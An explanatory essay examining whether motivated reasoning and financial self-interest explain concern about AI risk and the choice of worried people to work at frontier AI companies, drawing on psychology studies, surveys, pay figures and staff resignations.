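Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already wants. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) reviewed experiments on it and proposed a mechanism. People who want a conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and don't realise that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. But they accept the conclusion only if they can build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, so strong evidence often forces them to accept conclusions they dislike.

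In one experiment, participants saw a man get a perfect score on history questions. Some expected him to be their partner in a coming quiz, and others expected him to be their opponent. The people who wanted a strong partner rated his ability higher. Those who wanted a weak opponent attributed more of his score to luck and thought the average student would also do well, but they still rated him above average. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, so the difference came from what people wanted, and the perfect score limited how large the difference could be.

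In a study that comes closer to Matthews's charge, management students tended to think that the qualities they had were the important ones for success as an executive. By analogy, programmers would overestimate how much humanity's survival depends on programming. However, researchers cannot assign skills at random, and Kunda points out that people with different strengths may have held different beliefs to begin with. A programmer may also worry about AI because she understands it better.

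The theory also predicts that people will resist alarming conclusions. Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Men's opinions did not depend on how much they consumed. An AI researcher who reads that AI may kill everyone is in a similar position to the women who consumed a lot of caffeine, because the claim threatens her livelihood as well as her life. Motivated reasoning could therefore explain some researchers' dismissal of the risk as easily as others' concern about it.

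Careful thought does not always reduce bias. People who know in advance that they will have to justify a judgement usually show less bias. But Kunda suspected that when people also want a particular answer, high stakes may make them work harder at defending it. Nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote. If she was right, the long and ingenious arguments on both sides of the AI debate do not prove that the people making them are unbiased.

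Later tests raise doubts about how large the effect is. Scurich and Shniderman (2014) found in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* that readers thought the same invented study was sound when its result agreed with their beliefs and unsound when it didn't. But it can be reasonable to distrust a result that contradicts well-founded beliefs, so this is not clear evidence of wishful thinking. In one study reported in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, participants' attitudes to stricter emissions rules had a correlation of only 0.09 with the direction of their errors in interpreting data, so attitudes would account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in bias. The sample contained few opponents of regulation, which may have hidden a stronger effect.

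### Wiblin's reply

Robert Wiblin (2015) answered Matthews four months later in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*. He argued that the first people to worry about AI were more often mathematicians, philosophers or people who worked across several fields than computer scientists, who had, if anything, been slow to share the concern. Wiblin himself had been studying genetics and economics.

This corrects a fact but only partly answers the charge. One commenter thought Matthews should have written "math" or "math and philosophy" instead of computer science. Much of the work on AI risk at the time was mathematics and philosophy, so the people who worried about it early had also found a problem that needed their skills. Wiblin is a better counterexample, since he didn't think he was qualified to do any of the work.

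He next argued that the belief led to despair more often than to heroism. Most early worriers saw no clear path to a solution and thought they could do nothing useful. Kunda's caffeine study supports him, because people usually resist a frightening conclusion. But a frightening belief can also be flattering. Wiblin himself mentions that people throughout history have tended to think, usually wrongly, that they were living at a uniquely important time.

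Wiblin added that nearly everyone he knew who was especially worried about AI had previously expected to do a lot of good in another cause, such as reducing poverty or the suffering of farm animals. This is good evidence that they did not become worried simply because they needed a purpose, though a programmer who had been donating to charity might still have enjoyed learning that her technical skill mattered more than her salary. All three points rest on Wiblin's memory of people he knew, not on a survey of how they came to their views.

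Finally, Wiblin argued that the charge would prove nothing even if it were true. If chefs and musicians were the most worried about AI, critics would dismiss them as amateurs. Someone who distrusts experts because they have a stake in the subject, and everyone else because they don't understand it, can't learn from anyone. He thought it natural that people close to a technology notice its dangers first, as physicists did with nuclear weapons.

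One of his readers added that the money in computer science was in ordinary companies, not AI research, so a computer scientist who wanted wealth and glory would do better to believe in earning a high salary and donating much of it. Another suggested that Matthews's charge was really about the remedy. Computer scientists might be right that AI is dangerous but biased in thinking that the solution is more computer science, when political lobbying might do more. This version of the charge is more plausible, because people who agree about a danger still have to choose between remedies, and their skills make them more useful for some remedies than others.

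### The conclusion a programmer would have preferred

If worried programmers had only wanted a flattering excuse, a better one would have been that AI was dangerous and that careful people should therefore build it as fast as possible. The table gives rough judgements of what a programmer in 2015 would have gained from reaching each of five conclusions.

| Conclusion | Money and prestige | Technical skill is central | A part in preventing disaster |
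|---|---|---|---|
| AI is harmless, so build it | High | Yes | No |
| AI is dangerous, so careful people should build it first | High | Yes | Yes |
| AI is dangerous, so do safety research | Low | Yes | Yes |
| AI is dangerous, so governments should stop it | Low | No | Yes |
| Poverty matters more, so earn a lot and donate | High | No | No |

The second conclusion offers all three rewards. Some worried people reached it, including founders of the companies that now lead the field, but most writers who shared the worry called capabilities work harmful. MIRI moved in the opposite direction from what self-interest would predict. It first planned to build superhuman AI itself, which is the most exciting job in the table, and then turned to alignment research. It later called for a halt, and its staff gave up the idea that their own technical work would be enough.

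This is fairly strong evidence that money did not lead most early worriers to believe in the danger, but much weaker evidence against subtler motives. Technical skill is still central to safety research, which also gives researchers a part in preventing disaster and the moral satisfaction of having refused a better-paid job. Anyone who valued those rewards more than money would have preferred the third conclusion to the second.

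Kunda's theory also explains why people might not have chosen the most flattering conclusion even if they were biased. They need a justification that seems reasonable, and it is hard to justify hurrying to build something one expects to kill everyone. They could instead have settled on the most attractive conclusion they could defend.

Not everyone gave up the attractive conclusion as readily as the public advice suggests. Holden Karnofsky (2016), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recalled that MIRI's staff had once seemed to think they might build general AI themselves, well ahead of anybody else. Agrippa complained in *Agrippa's Shortform*, a post on the effective altruists' online forum, of constantly meeting capabilities researchers although "we agreed capabilities research was really bad". A single complaint can't show how common such careers were, but it does show that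 what people do doesn't always match their stated opinions.

### Safety work since the money arrived

Few people could have gone into AI safety for the money in 2015. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research on future risks from AI, five times their combined budgets.

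Philanthropists spent more than $100 million on AI safety in 2024, by the estimate given earlier. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation, a major funder of the field, directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50 per cent above the previous year. That total covers all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, so it doesn't measure safety funding. Governments and frontier companies also employ safety researchers. Many safety fellowships reject nearly all their applicants.

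There seem to be no good public surveys of safety researchers' pay. Chen and colleagues recently paid $150 an hour to human researchers who competed with their AI agents. That would come to $300,000 for a 2,000-hour year, but the researchers worked for at most eight hours, and few nonprofits could pay that much. Safety staff at frontier companies may also own shares in their employer, which gives them a financial reason to consider its models safe.

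Matthews's charge therefore applies better to someone who joins the field today than to the people he met. A graduate can now get a respected job, a good salary and admired colleagues by deciding that AI risk is the most important problem. People who joined early also have something to lose. A researcher with ten years in the field who found strong evidence that alignment was easy could lose her reputation and her next grant by accepting it. Even if money played no part in these people's original reasons, it could make them slow to change their minds.

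However, the field's remedies have become more varied. By the earlier count, nearly half of the people who worked full-time on AI safety in 2025 did policy, advocacy or other non-technical work. That share would be surprising if computer scientists had merely persuaded each other to do computer science. The count doesn't record what these people studied, so some of them may be computer scientists who changed professions.

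### What AI researchers outside the field believe

Surveys of AI researchers in general are a useful check, because most of these researchers would gain nothing from more safety funding. In an early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), experts saw about a one-in-three chance that high-level AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Those categories include outcomes far less serious than extinction.

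In a larger survey in 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. When the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard answered a similar question before the event began, their mean was 50.5 per cent. They had chosen to attend, so the gap suggests that people who seek out discussions of AI risk would be a misleading guide to expert opinion.

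At least half of the researchers in the 2023 survey thus put the chance that their own field would end in catastrophe at 5 per cent or more. Most would find it more convenient to believe the chance was zero. However, one reader of *No, CS majors didn’t delude themselves* observed that researchers in any field like to think their work matters, and a technology that might destroy the world certainly does. Self-importance could make AI researchers overestimate both the good and the harm AI will do.

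In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements. Two-thirds of the experts were academics, about 18 worked in industry and about ten were safety researchers. The table gives the average answers to three of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
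|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Each group's views on the size of the risk suit its job. But the gap between industry and academia is small and could easily be due to chance, and industry staff were the most likely to reject the complaint that safety work wastes time. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship.

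The large gap in concern between safety researchers and everyone else has at least three possible explanations. Worried people may choose safety jobs, the jobs may make people worried, or people who study the risk may learn that it is greater than they thought. Field favours an explanation based on knowledge, since the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. But someone who finds the danger implausible has little reason to study it. A better test would follow the same people for several years and compare their estimates before and after they changed jobs.

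Forecasts from people whose careers don't depend on AI provide another check. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) compares experts with superforecasters, people who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. So people seem to expect serious harm even without a professional stake in AI. But people can expect an accident that kills 50 people without fearing extinction.

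### Whether company warnings are marketing

Critics make the more cynical charge that executives at frontier companies warn of AI ending the world because such warnings make their products sound powerful, draw attention away from the harm AI already does, and encourage rules that only rich companies can afford to follow.

Sam Altman's statements give this charge some support, because he expressed more fear in public when doing so helped him recruit than when it might have invited regulation. He warned about superhuman AI in February 2015, and OpenAI soon raised money and hired researchers to deal with the threat. In November 2023, when the company had a popular product and governments were considering regulation, he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. He may honestly have changed his mind.

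The behaviour of larger technology companies is evidence against the charge of self-interest. If talk of extinction sold products, their leaders should have joined in. Instead, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed a Californian AI safety bill in 2024. Their opposition suggests that they were not seeking strict rules to keep competitors out, though they may still have wanted the attention without any obligations.

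People with no AI product to sell give the same warnings. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, has spent his career mainly in universities. Shane Legg gave his 2011 warning years before DeepMind had anything to advertise. Companies have also sometimes put caution ahead of their commercial interests, as Anthropic did when it held back its Mythos model for several months, which is harder to explain as marketing than a warning alone.

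Self-interest therefore explains when and how executives warn about AI more convincingly than it explains why they believe in the danger. It is reasonable to be suspicious when a company announces that a new model is frighteningly capable shortly before customers can buy it, but a warning that leads the company to delay the model is harder to explain as advertising.

### When a motive matters

One of Wiblin's commenters used an example from an essay on how to disagree. If a senator argues that senators should earn more, the fact that he would benefit doesn't make his argument wrong, and anyone who disagrees has to show what is wrong with it. Similarly, pointing out that alignment researchers would enjoy spending decades on their research doesn't refute the claim that it needs decades of serial time.

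An expert's motives matter when listeners can't check a claim themselves. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is serious. An expert with nothing to gain would call it serious 90 per cent of the time if it were, and 30 per cent of the time if it weren't. That expert's warning should raise the listener's estimate to 25 per cent. Now suppose the expert's salary depends on the danger, and they would call it serious 80 per cent of the time even if it weren't. If the other figures stay the same, the warning should raise the estimate to only 11 per cent. If the expert would give the warning whether or not the danger was serious, it should not change the estimate at all.

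A warning deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest. Suppose an expert who sells the product would warn of the danger 40 per cent of the time if it were serious and only 5 per cent of the time if it weren't. That warning should raise the listener's estimate of the chance that the danger is serious from 10 to 47 per cent. This is why opinions from ordinary AI researchers, or from people who gave up money to speak, are better evidence for outsiders than opinions from people whose organisations raise funds to fight the risk. It also answers Wiblin's dilemma about experts and chefs, since a listener can look for experts whose interests favour the opposite view.

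If a hundred researchers attend the same conferences and depend on the same few funders, they may share the same biases, and their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than the opinion of a handful of them. Motives can also affect which arguments reach the public. A field that pays people to find dangers will produce more careful arguments for danger than against it, even if every one of those arguments is honest. A reader who checks them all and finds no error should still ask how much effort has gone into the opposite case. The same applies to arguments from companies that earn money by building AI, which have far more money to spend than the field that looks for dangers.

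Wiblin thought it unhelpful to accuse opponents of bias without evidence of how strong the biases on each side are. That evidence is still poor, so our engineer would do better to examine the arguments themselves where she can. When she has to rely on what others tell her, she should ask what each of them would lose by changing their mind.

### What Matthews has said since

In April 2026 Matthews withdrew much of his criticism, writing in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" (Matthews 2026). In 2015 he had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thinks these institutions are worse at prediction than he had believed, or have less reason to try. He also admits he was prejudiced against anything that sounded like futurism.

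Matthews has come to trust the people who worried early, partly because of how their lives and predictions turned out. At the conference he had met Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic and helped create the study of what happens inside AI models, and Amanda Askell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, who now shapes the character of Anthropic's Claude. He also cites forecasters from the same circle who correctly predicted most of AI's progress in 2025 and erred mainly by underestimating AI companies' revenue.

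His retraction concerns how seriously he took AI, and he does not return to whether computer scientists had flattered themselves. The successful predictions he lists are mostly about how fast AI would improve and how much companies would spend on it. Someone can predict both correctly and still be wrong about whether AI will cause a catastrophe or whether safety research will prevent one. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a reply by henryaj, argues that being right may have made things worse.

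Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety research. By the standard he applied to the computer science majors, his change of mind deserves somewhat less weight than it would if he were still a journalist. But he discloses his employer, and readers can check the predictions he cites.

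## Whether self-interest explains capability careers among the worried

People who fear AI and build it have more to gain from their conclusions than the people Matthews met in 2015. A programmer who decides that worried people should work at a frontier company gets wealth, absorbing work, admired colleagues and the feeling of helping to save the world. Our engineer should therefore be careful when people who hold such jobs recommend them. She should also ask whether the job would change her own views.

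### What the jobs offer

Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock market listing in history. Nearly all of its employees are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. Jasmine Sun, a writer who interviews AI researchers in San Francisco, told 80,000 Hours that companies poach the most sought-after researchers with pay packages of $100 million. In 2025, Anthropic commonly advertised research engineer salaries of more than $300,000 a year, not counting shares.

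Shares can bias employees more than a salary does, because their value depends on the company's success. If a pause in development lowers the share price by a tenth, an employee with $2 million in shares loses $200,000. Employees also have to wait for their shares to vest, or become their property, so leaving early can be expensive.

Sun found that fear also draws people to these jobs. Many AI workers expect AI to take over most paid work, and some think only people who own part of a frontier company will be secure afterwards. She considers talk of a "permanent underclass" partly an edgy joke, but she has heard it in enough private conversations to believe it affects where people work. A doctoral student at Berkeley told her that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early to take jobs at AI companies. The more powerful people with this view expect AI to become, the more reason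 they have to want shares in an AI company, so they have the same job in mind whether they act from fear of AI or from self-interest.

The effect of status is less clear. Sun says that investors and start-up founders use "doomer" as an insult for people who want to slow AI down, which may put young people off safety work. But technical safety researchers are well respected among other AI researchers, partly because some of the field's most famous scientists share their concerns.

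### Suspicious convergence

Effective altruists use the term "suspicious convergence" for cases where the option that suits a person best also turns out to be the best for the world. The phrase became common after Gregory Lewis's 2016 essay *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. Two different goals rarely have the same best option, so someone who finds that they do should check whether one goal has influenced their judgement of the other.

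Suppose our engineer is choosing between ten jobs, and pay has no connection with how much good a job does. The chance that the best-paid job also does the most good is 1 in 10. Suppose too that she would always recognise this if it were true, but that bias would lead her to believe it half the time when it was false. She would then conclude that the best-paid job does the most good 55 per cent of the time, and she would be right in about 18 per cent of those cases (10 out of 55).

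However, pay and effects on the world may well be related. Frontier companies pay so much because a few people can make a large difference to what the companies build. The best-paid job is therefore more likely to be the most beneficial of the ten, and also more likely to be the most harmful. High pay is a reason to examine the job carefully, but it is weak evidence of whether the job does good or harm.

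Examining the question carefully may not help much, because it involves so many uncertain considerations. One expert in the 80,000 Hours consultation listed six. Three favour capabilities work: more worried people would gain useful skills, they could build political will for safety inside the companies, and faster progress would leave fewer companies in the race at the critical time. The other three concern careers, geopolitics and the time lost for safety work. The expert thought the two sides were similar in size and that nobody should be confident of the answer.

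In such cases, small biases can decide the result. Suppose an engineer finds three benefits and three harms in taking a job, each worth 10 units. If she overestimates each benefit by a fifth and underestimates each harm by a fifth, she gets 36 units of benefit and 24 of harm, and concludes that the job is clearly worthwhile. The opposite bias would make the job look harmful by the same margin. Nobody could show that any one of her six estimates was unreasonable. Many of the supposed benefits also lie in the future, so she can't check them against experience.

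### Taking the stated reasons at face value

Worried people who work at frontier companies say they expect their work to make the world safer, and that is the simplest explanation for why they do it. The evidence that they are sincere is better than a cynic might expect, and some of it comes from critics. Shaya Zarkesh did reinforcement-learning research at Anthropic from October 2024 and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He resigned in 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He still wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world.

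Some of them had promised to give money away long before they had much. Amodei was an unknown graduate student when he joined Giving What We Can in 2010, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to charity. At least 50 current and former Anthropic employees, executives and investors have made the same pledge, according to madata.gr's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, a Greek article based on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. The article also cites an estimate by *The Economist* that the 10 per cent pledged by three co-founders is now worth about $6 billion. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

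These pledges are good evidence that the donors care about more than money, but they don't remove the financial incentive. If an employee's shares rise by $1 million, a 10 per cent pledge leaves her $900,000 of the gain before tax. A promise to live on a fixed income and give away everything else would remove nearly all of the incentive.

Donors can also be biased for reasons other than greed. Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to consider that work he was proud of might have made the world worse, and he thinks the idea is especially uncomfortable for people whose identity rests on altruism. One of Anthropic's main reasons for pushing the frontier is that it doesn't trust its competitors to lead. Zarkesh argues that this gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of them, since its own work becomes harder to justify if they are more responsible than it assumed.

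### Whether donations could outweigh the harm

Taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary is called earning to give. Our engineer might argue that even if her work is slightly harmful, her donations would pay for enough safety research to make up for it. In the earlier illustration, an ordinary capabilities researcher adds one in a million to the risk of catastrophe each year, and an average safety researcher removes 29 in a million. Suppose also that $300,000 pays for one extra safety researcher for a year. The table shows how much each person would have to donate.

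| Person | To cancel the harm | To do as much good as in a safety job |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary capabilities researcher | $10,000 a year | $310,000 a year |
| One of the 100 most productive | $520,000 a year | $820,000 a year |
| Someone whose insight brings general AI forward by six months | $52 million, once | – |

On these figures, almost any frontier company employee could afford to donate enough to offset the harm of ordinary work, and many could afford to do as much good as they would in a safety job. But the figures depend on each $300,000 producing a new and competent safety researcher, which is unlikely because experienced supervisors are scarce. If only a fifth of each donation paid for research that would not otherwise have happened, an ordinary researcher would have to give about $1.6 million a year to do as much good as they would in a safety job.

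The same calculation implies that about $100 million would make up for bringing general AI forward by a whole year, which is implausibly little. A donor could provide the money in a day, but a field of perhaps 1,400 people can't quickly find and train 345 more good researchers, and no amount of money could recover the time lost for research that has to be done in sequence.

The co-founders' $6 billion is about 50 times what philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2024, so it could transform the field if they spent it on safety. But the 10 per cent pledge allows donors to support other causes, such as reducing poverty. Researchers would also need to receive the money early enough to use it before general AI arrives. And a safety organisation that depends on Anthropic shares may hesitate to criticise Anthropic or to support a pause that would lower the share price.

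Earning to give is a better reason to donate for someone who already has a capabilities job than a reason to take one. If a bank offered our engineer $100,000 a year less than a frontier AI company, she could take the AI job and donate the difference, which would fund about a third of a safety researcher. One researcher reduces the risk by about 10 in a million. On the illustrative figures, the donation would outweigh the harm from her capabilities work by a factor of ten, but only if she actually gave the money and safety organisations could use it well.

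### Why company staff might be more optimistic

An expert in the 80,000 Hours consultation noticed that people at capabilities companies tend to think, or come to think, that alignment will be fairly easy. This may be because optimists are more likely to take the jobs, because the workplace changes people's minds, or because insiders have better evidence. The expert suspected that motivated reasoning and the wish to fit in explained much of the pattern.

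Researchers could not tell these explanations apart with a single survey of staff. Suppose a company hires 50 people who are worried about extinction and 50 who aren't, and nobody changes their mind. If a fifth of the worried people leave each year, but only a twentieth of the others, the worried share of the remaining staff falls from 50 to 37 per cent in three years. Somebody who surveyed the staff at both points might wrongly conclude that the company had reassured them. Researchers would have to follow the same people from before they joined until after they left.

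| Explanation | Views on joining | Views while employed | Views after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists join | More optimistic than outsiders | Little change | Little change |
| The workplace changes people | Similar to outsiders | More optimistic over time, without new evidence | Move back towards outsiders' views |
| Insiders know more | Similar to outsiders | Change after particular results | Stay the same unless new evidence appears |

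If insiders are more optimistic because they know more, outsiders who see the same confidential results should become more optimistic too, and insiders should be better at predicting how new models behave. The inspectors whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could test the first prediction by recording their views before they arrive and again after they see the evidence.

Most of the existing evidence comes from individuals. Zarkesh wrote that he didn't fully appreciate his own motivated reasoning until he had left and held hundreds of conversations with people elsewhere. This fits the second explanation, but he already had doubts when he resigned, and many of the people he then spoke to worked in AI safety or the media, so his new surroundings may also have influenced him. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), Ivan Vendrov, who had worked at Anthropic about three years earlier,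 recalled a mixture of fear and greed that had "paralyzed" him there. When Mrinank Sharma resigned as Anthropic's head of safeguards research, he wrote that he had seen in himself how hard it is to let values govern actions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*.

At Anthropic, though, many staff aren't optimistic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. If senior people see more of the confidential evidence, this counts against the idea that such evidence is reassuring. But senior staff may also be more concerned because they joined when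 the company was smaller and recruited mainly from worried people.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed the letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development. Signing was voluntary, so the number doesn't measure what share of staff agree. Field's survey of AI experts included too few industry staff to settle the question.

Sun's off-the-record interviews suggest that many researchers do this work without being optimistic. They often told her that the benefits would be worth the risk, or that somebody would build general AI anyway. It was not unusual for them to estimate a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everybody. Culture also varies between companies and within them. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's technical staff understand the dangers better than staff elsewhere, but that much of the company expects to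 muddle through because it is better run than its rivals.

The workplace may therefore change people's opinion of their competitors more than their opinion of alignment. Jacob Coxon, another former Anthropic researcher, said that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. An employee who thinks AI may kill everyone can feel as comfortable in her job as an optimist if she is sure that her rivals would be more reckless, so a good survey would ask about both AI risk and competitors.

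### Value drift

Value drift is a gradual change in a person's beliefs or aims that they would not have endorsed beforehand. The expert who listed six considerations described how it might happen. Someone joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, befriends AI researchers, comes to admire the systems they build, and ends up saying that AI risk is overblown. They never hear an argument that would have convinced them when they started. The expert would not have been surprised to hear of such a case but didn't claim to know of one.

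Even a modest chance of drift could change our engineer's decision. By the earlier estimate, two years on a capabilities team is the better route only if she has at least about a 53 per cent chance of moving to safety research afterwards. Suppose that chance is 60 per cent if she stays worried, but there is a 20 per cent chance that she loses her concern. Her overall chance of moving is then 48 per cent, and the capabilities job is no longer the better choice.

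A researcher who becomes less worried about AI risk while working at an AI company may have good reason to, such as strong evidence that alignment is easier than she had thought. To check whether her views have instead drifted because of her job, she could ask whether she can name the evidence and whether it would have convinced her before she had shares and friends at the company.

### What resignations prove

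Giving up money for a belief is some evidence that the belief is sincere. Coxon resigned in September after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts genuine, but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI beyond human ability without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

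By his own account, Coxon gave up all his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, because employees must stay for six before their shares vest (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). He kept his OpenAI shares, so he didn't give up everything he had earned from capabilities work, though his criticism of OpenAI could have reduced their value.

Daniel Kokotajlo took a greater financial risk when he left OpenAI in 2024, because the company threatened to cancel the vested shares of departing staff who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Kokotajlo refused so that he could speak freely, although by his account the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the practice became public that May, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, so he kept his.

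Both cases show that some worried employees will give up a great deal to act on their beliefs, but they are weak evidence about the employees who stay. AP reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, whereas a worried researcher who stays in the job rarely makes the news. If half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees were seriously worried and ten of them resigned over safety in a year, the resignation rate among the worried would be less than one in 250. That rate would be equally consistent with the rest sincerely believing that their work did good and with money or motivated reasoning keeping them there.

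The stated reasons for leaving also vary. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and called for safeguards like those in nuclear power and aviation. Mowshowitz describes him as not especially worried about existential risk, so his departure probably doesn't show that insiders expect extinction.

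The timing of departures would be more informative. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares. If worried employees tend to leave soon after their shares vest or a stock market listing allows them to sell, money probably kept some of them in their jobs. Anyone studying this would have to compare them with colleagues who weren't worried, since people leave for many reasons once they are rich.

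### Whether sincerity is an excuse

In the 2025 online debate mentioned earlier, the Anthropic capabilities researcher who saw a 25 per cent chance that the job was a terrible mistake also argued that taking a job at an AI company is not usually a serious wrong in itself. The researcher's reason was that most people who take one don't believe it does harm. A critic replied that ignorance doesn't remove responsibility, and that people who work hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud, for example, should still help the customers who lost money.

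This example shows a duty to repair the damage more clearly than it shows guilt. An employee might owe the customers help even if nobody could have discovered the fraud. The case for blaming the employee depends on how carefully they looked. The researcher agreed, and thought negligence or wilful ignorance was plausibly the main moral failing of many people at AI companies.

Another participant found AI researchers' ignorance hard to excuse, because most of them have heard the arguments and their own chief executives admit the danger. The researcher answered that people commonly fail to think such arguments through, and that early supporters of communism were not unusually wicked either. The participant objected that most people never seek a job with so much power over others, and that those who do have a duty to use that power well.

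Philosophers disagree about blame in such cases. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician William Clifford imagined a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sincerely believes that it is safe. Clifford held him guilty of the passengers' deaths when the ship sank, and thought he would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief. Gideon Rosen has argued that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance itself, which ultimately requires that they knowingly did something wrong. On Rosen's view, a researcher who never noticed that she was avoiding the arguments might be blameless.

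Our engineer could hardly use this defence, because she already believes that AI may kill everyone. She doesn't know whether her job would make that more likely. On the earlier figures, each year of ordinary capabilities work amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so investigating would be worth even several months of her time. If she investigates honestly and still gets it wrong, she is much less to blame than someone who was afraid to investigate.

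### Checks a person can use

Someone who is worried about AI risk and considering a capabilities job should first ask whether she would still want it if it paid no more than a safety job and impressed her friends no more than one. If not, she probably wants it partly for reasons other than safety. The job may still be the right choice, but she should demand stronger evidence for the benefits she hopes for.

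Before her first day, a worried person taking a capabilities job could write down what would make her leave. The conditions should be specific enough for a stranger to tell whether they have been met, such as "I haven't moved to a safety team by the end of 2028" or "the company stops admitting outside inspectors". According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later considered it desirable to push towards self-improving AI. An employee could accept each change as a small adjustment. One who had written in 2023 that she would leave if the company weakened its promise to pause would have had to decide in February 2026 whether to go.

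She could give her list to a friend outside the industry and ask them to bring it up once a year. The expert who warned of value drift advised people in capabilities jobs to keep friends who worry about existential risk and to keep reading new work about it. The expert would tentatively recommend such a job for learning skills, but only with those precautions, and would otherwise advise against it. Another expert preferred that alignment researchers spend part of their careers inside AI companies and part outside. Worried friends have biases too, so she should also know someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated and can explain why.

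One expert who thought people worry too much about speeding up capabilities still warned them to avoid financial or psychological situations that would make it hard to leave. An employee who earned $300,000, paid $100,000 in tax and lived on another $100,000 would save enough each year to live for a year without a job. She could also plan as if her unvested shares were worthless and sell her vested shares as soon as the rules allowed, so that her savings didn't depend on her employer's success.

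A researcher who can afford to leave may still stay if leaving would mean admitting that years of her work had done harm. She could make that admission easier by telling her friends from the start how likely she thinks the job is to be a mistake, and by telling them when that estimate changes.
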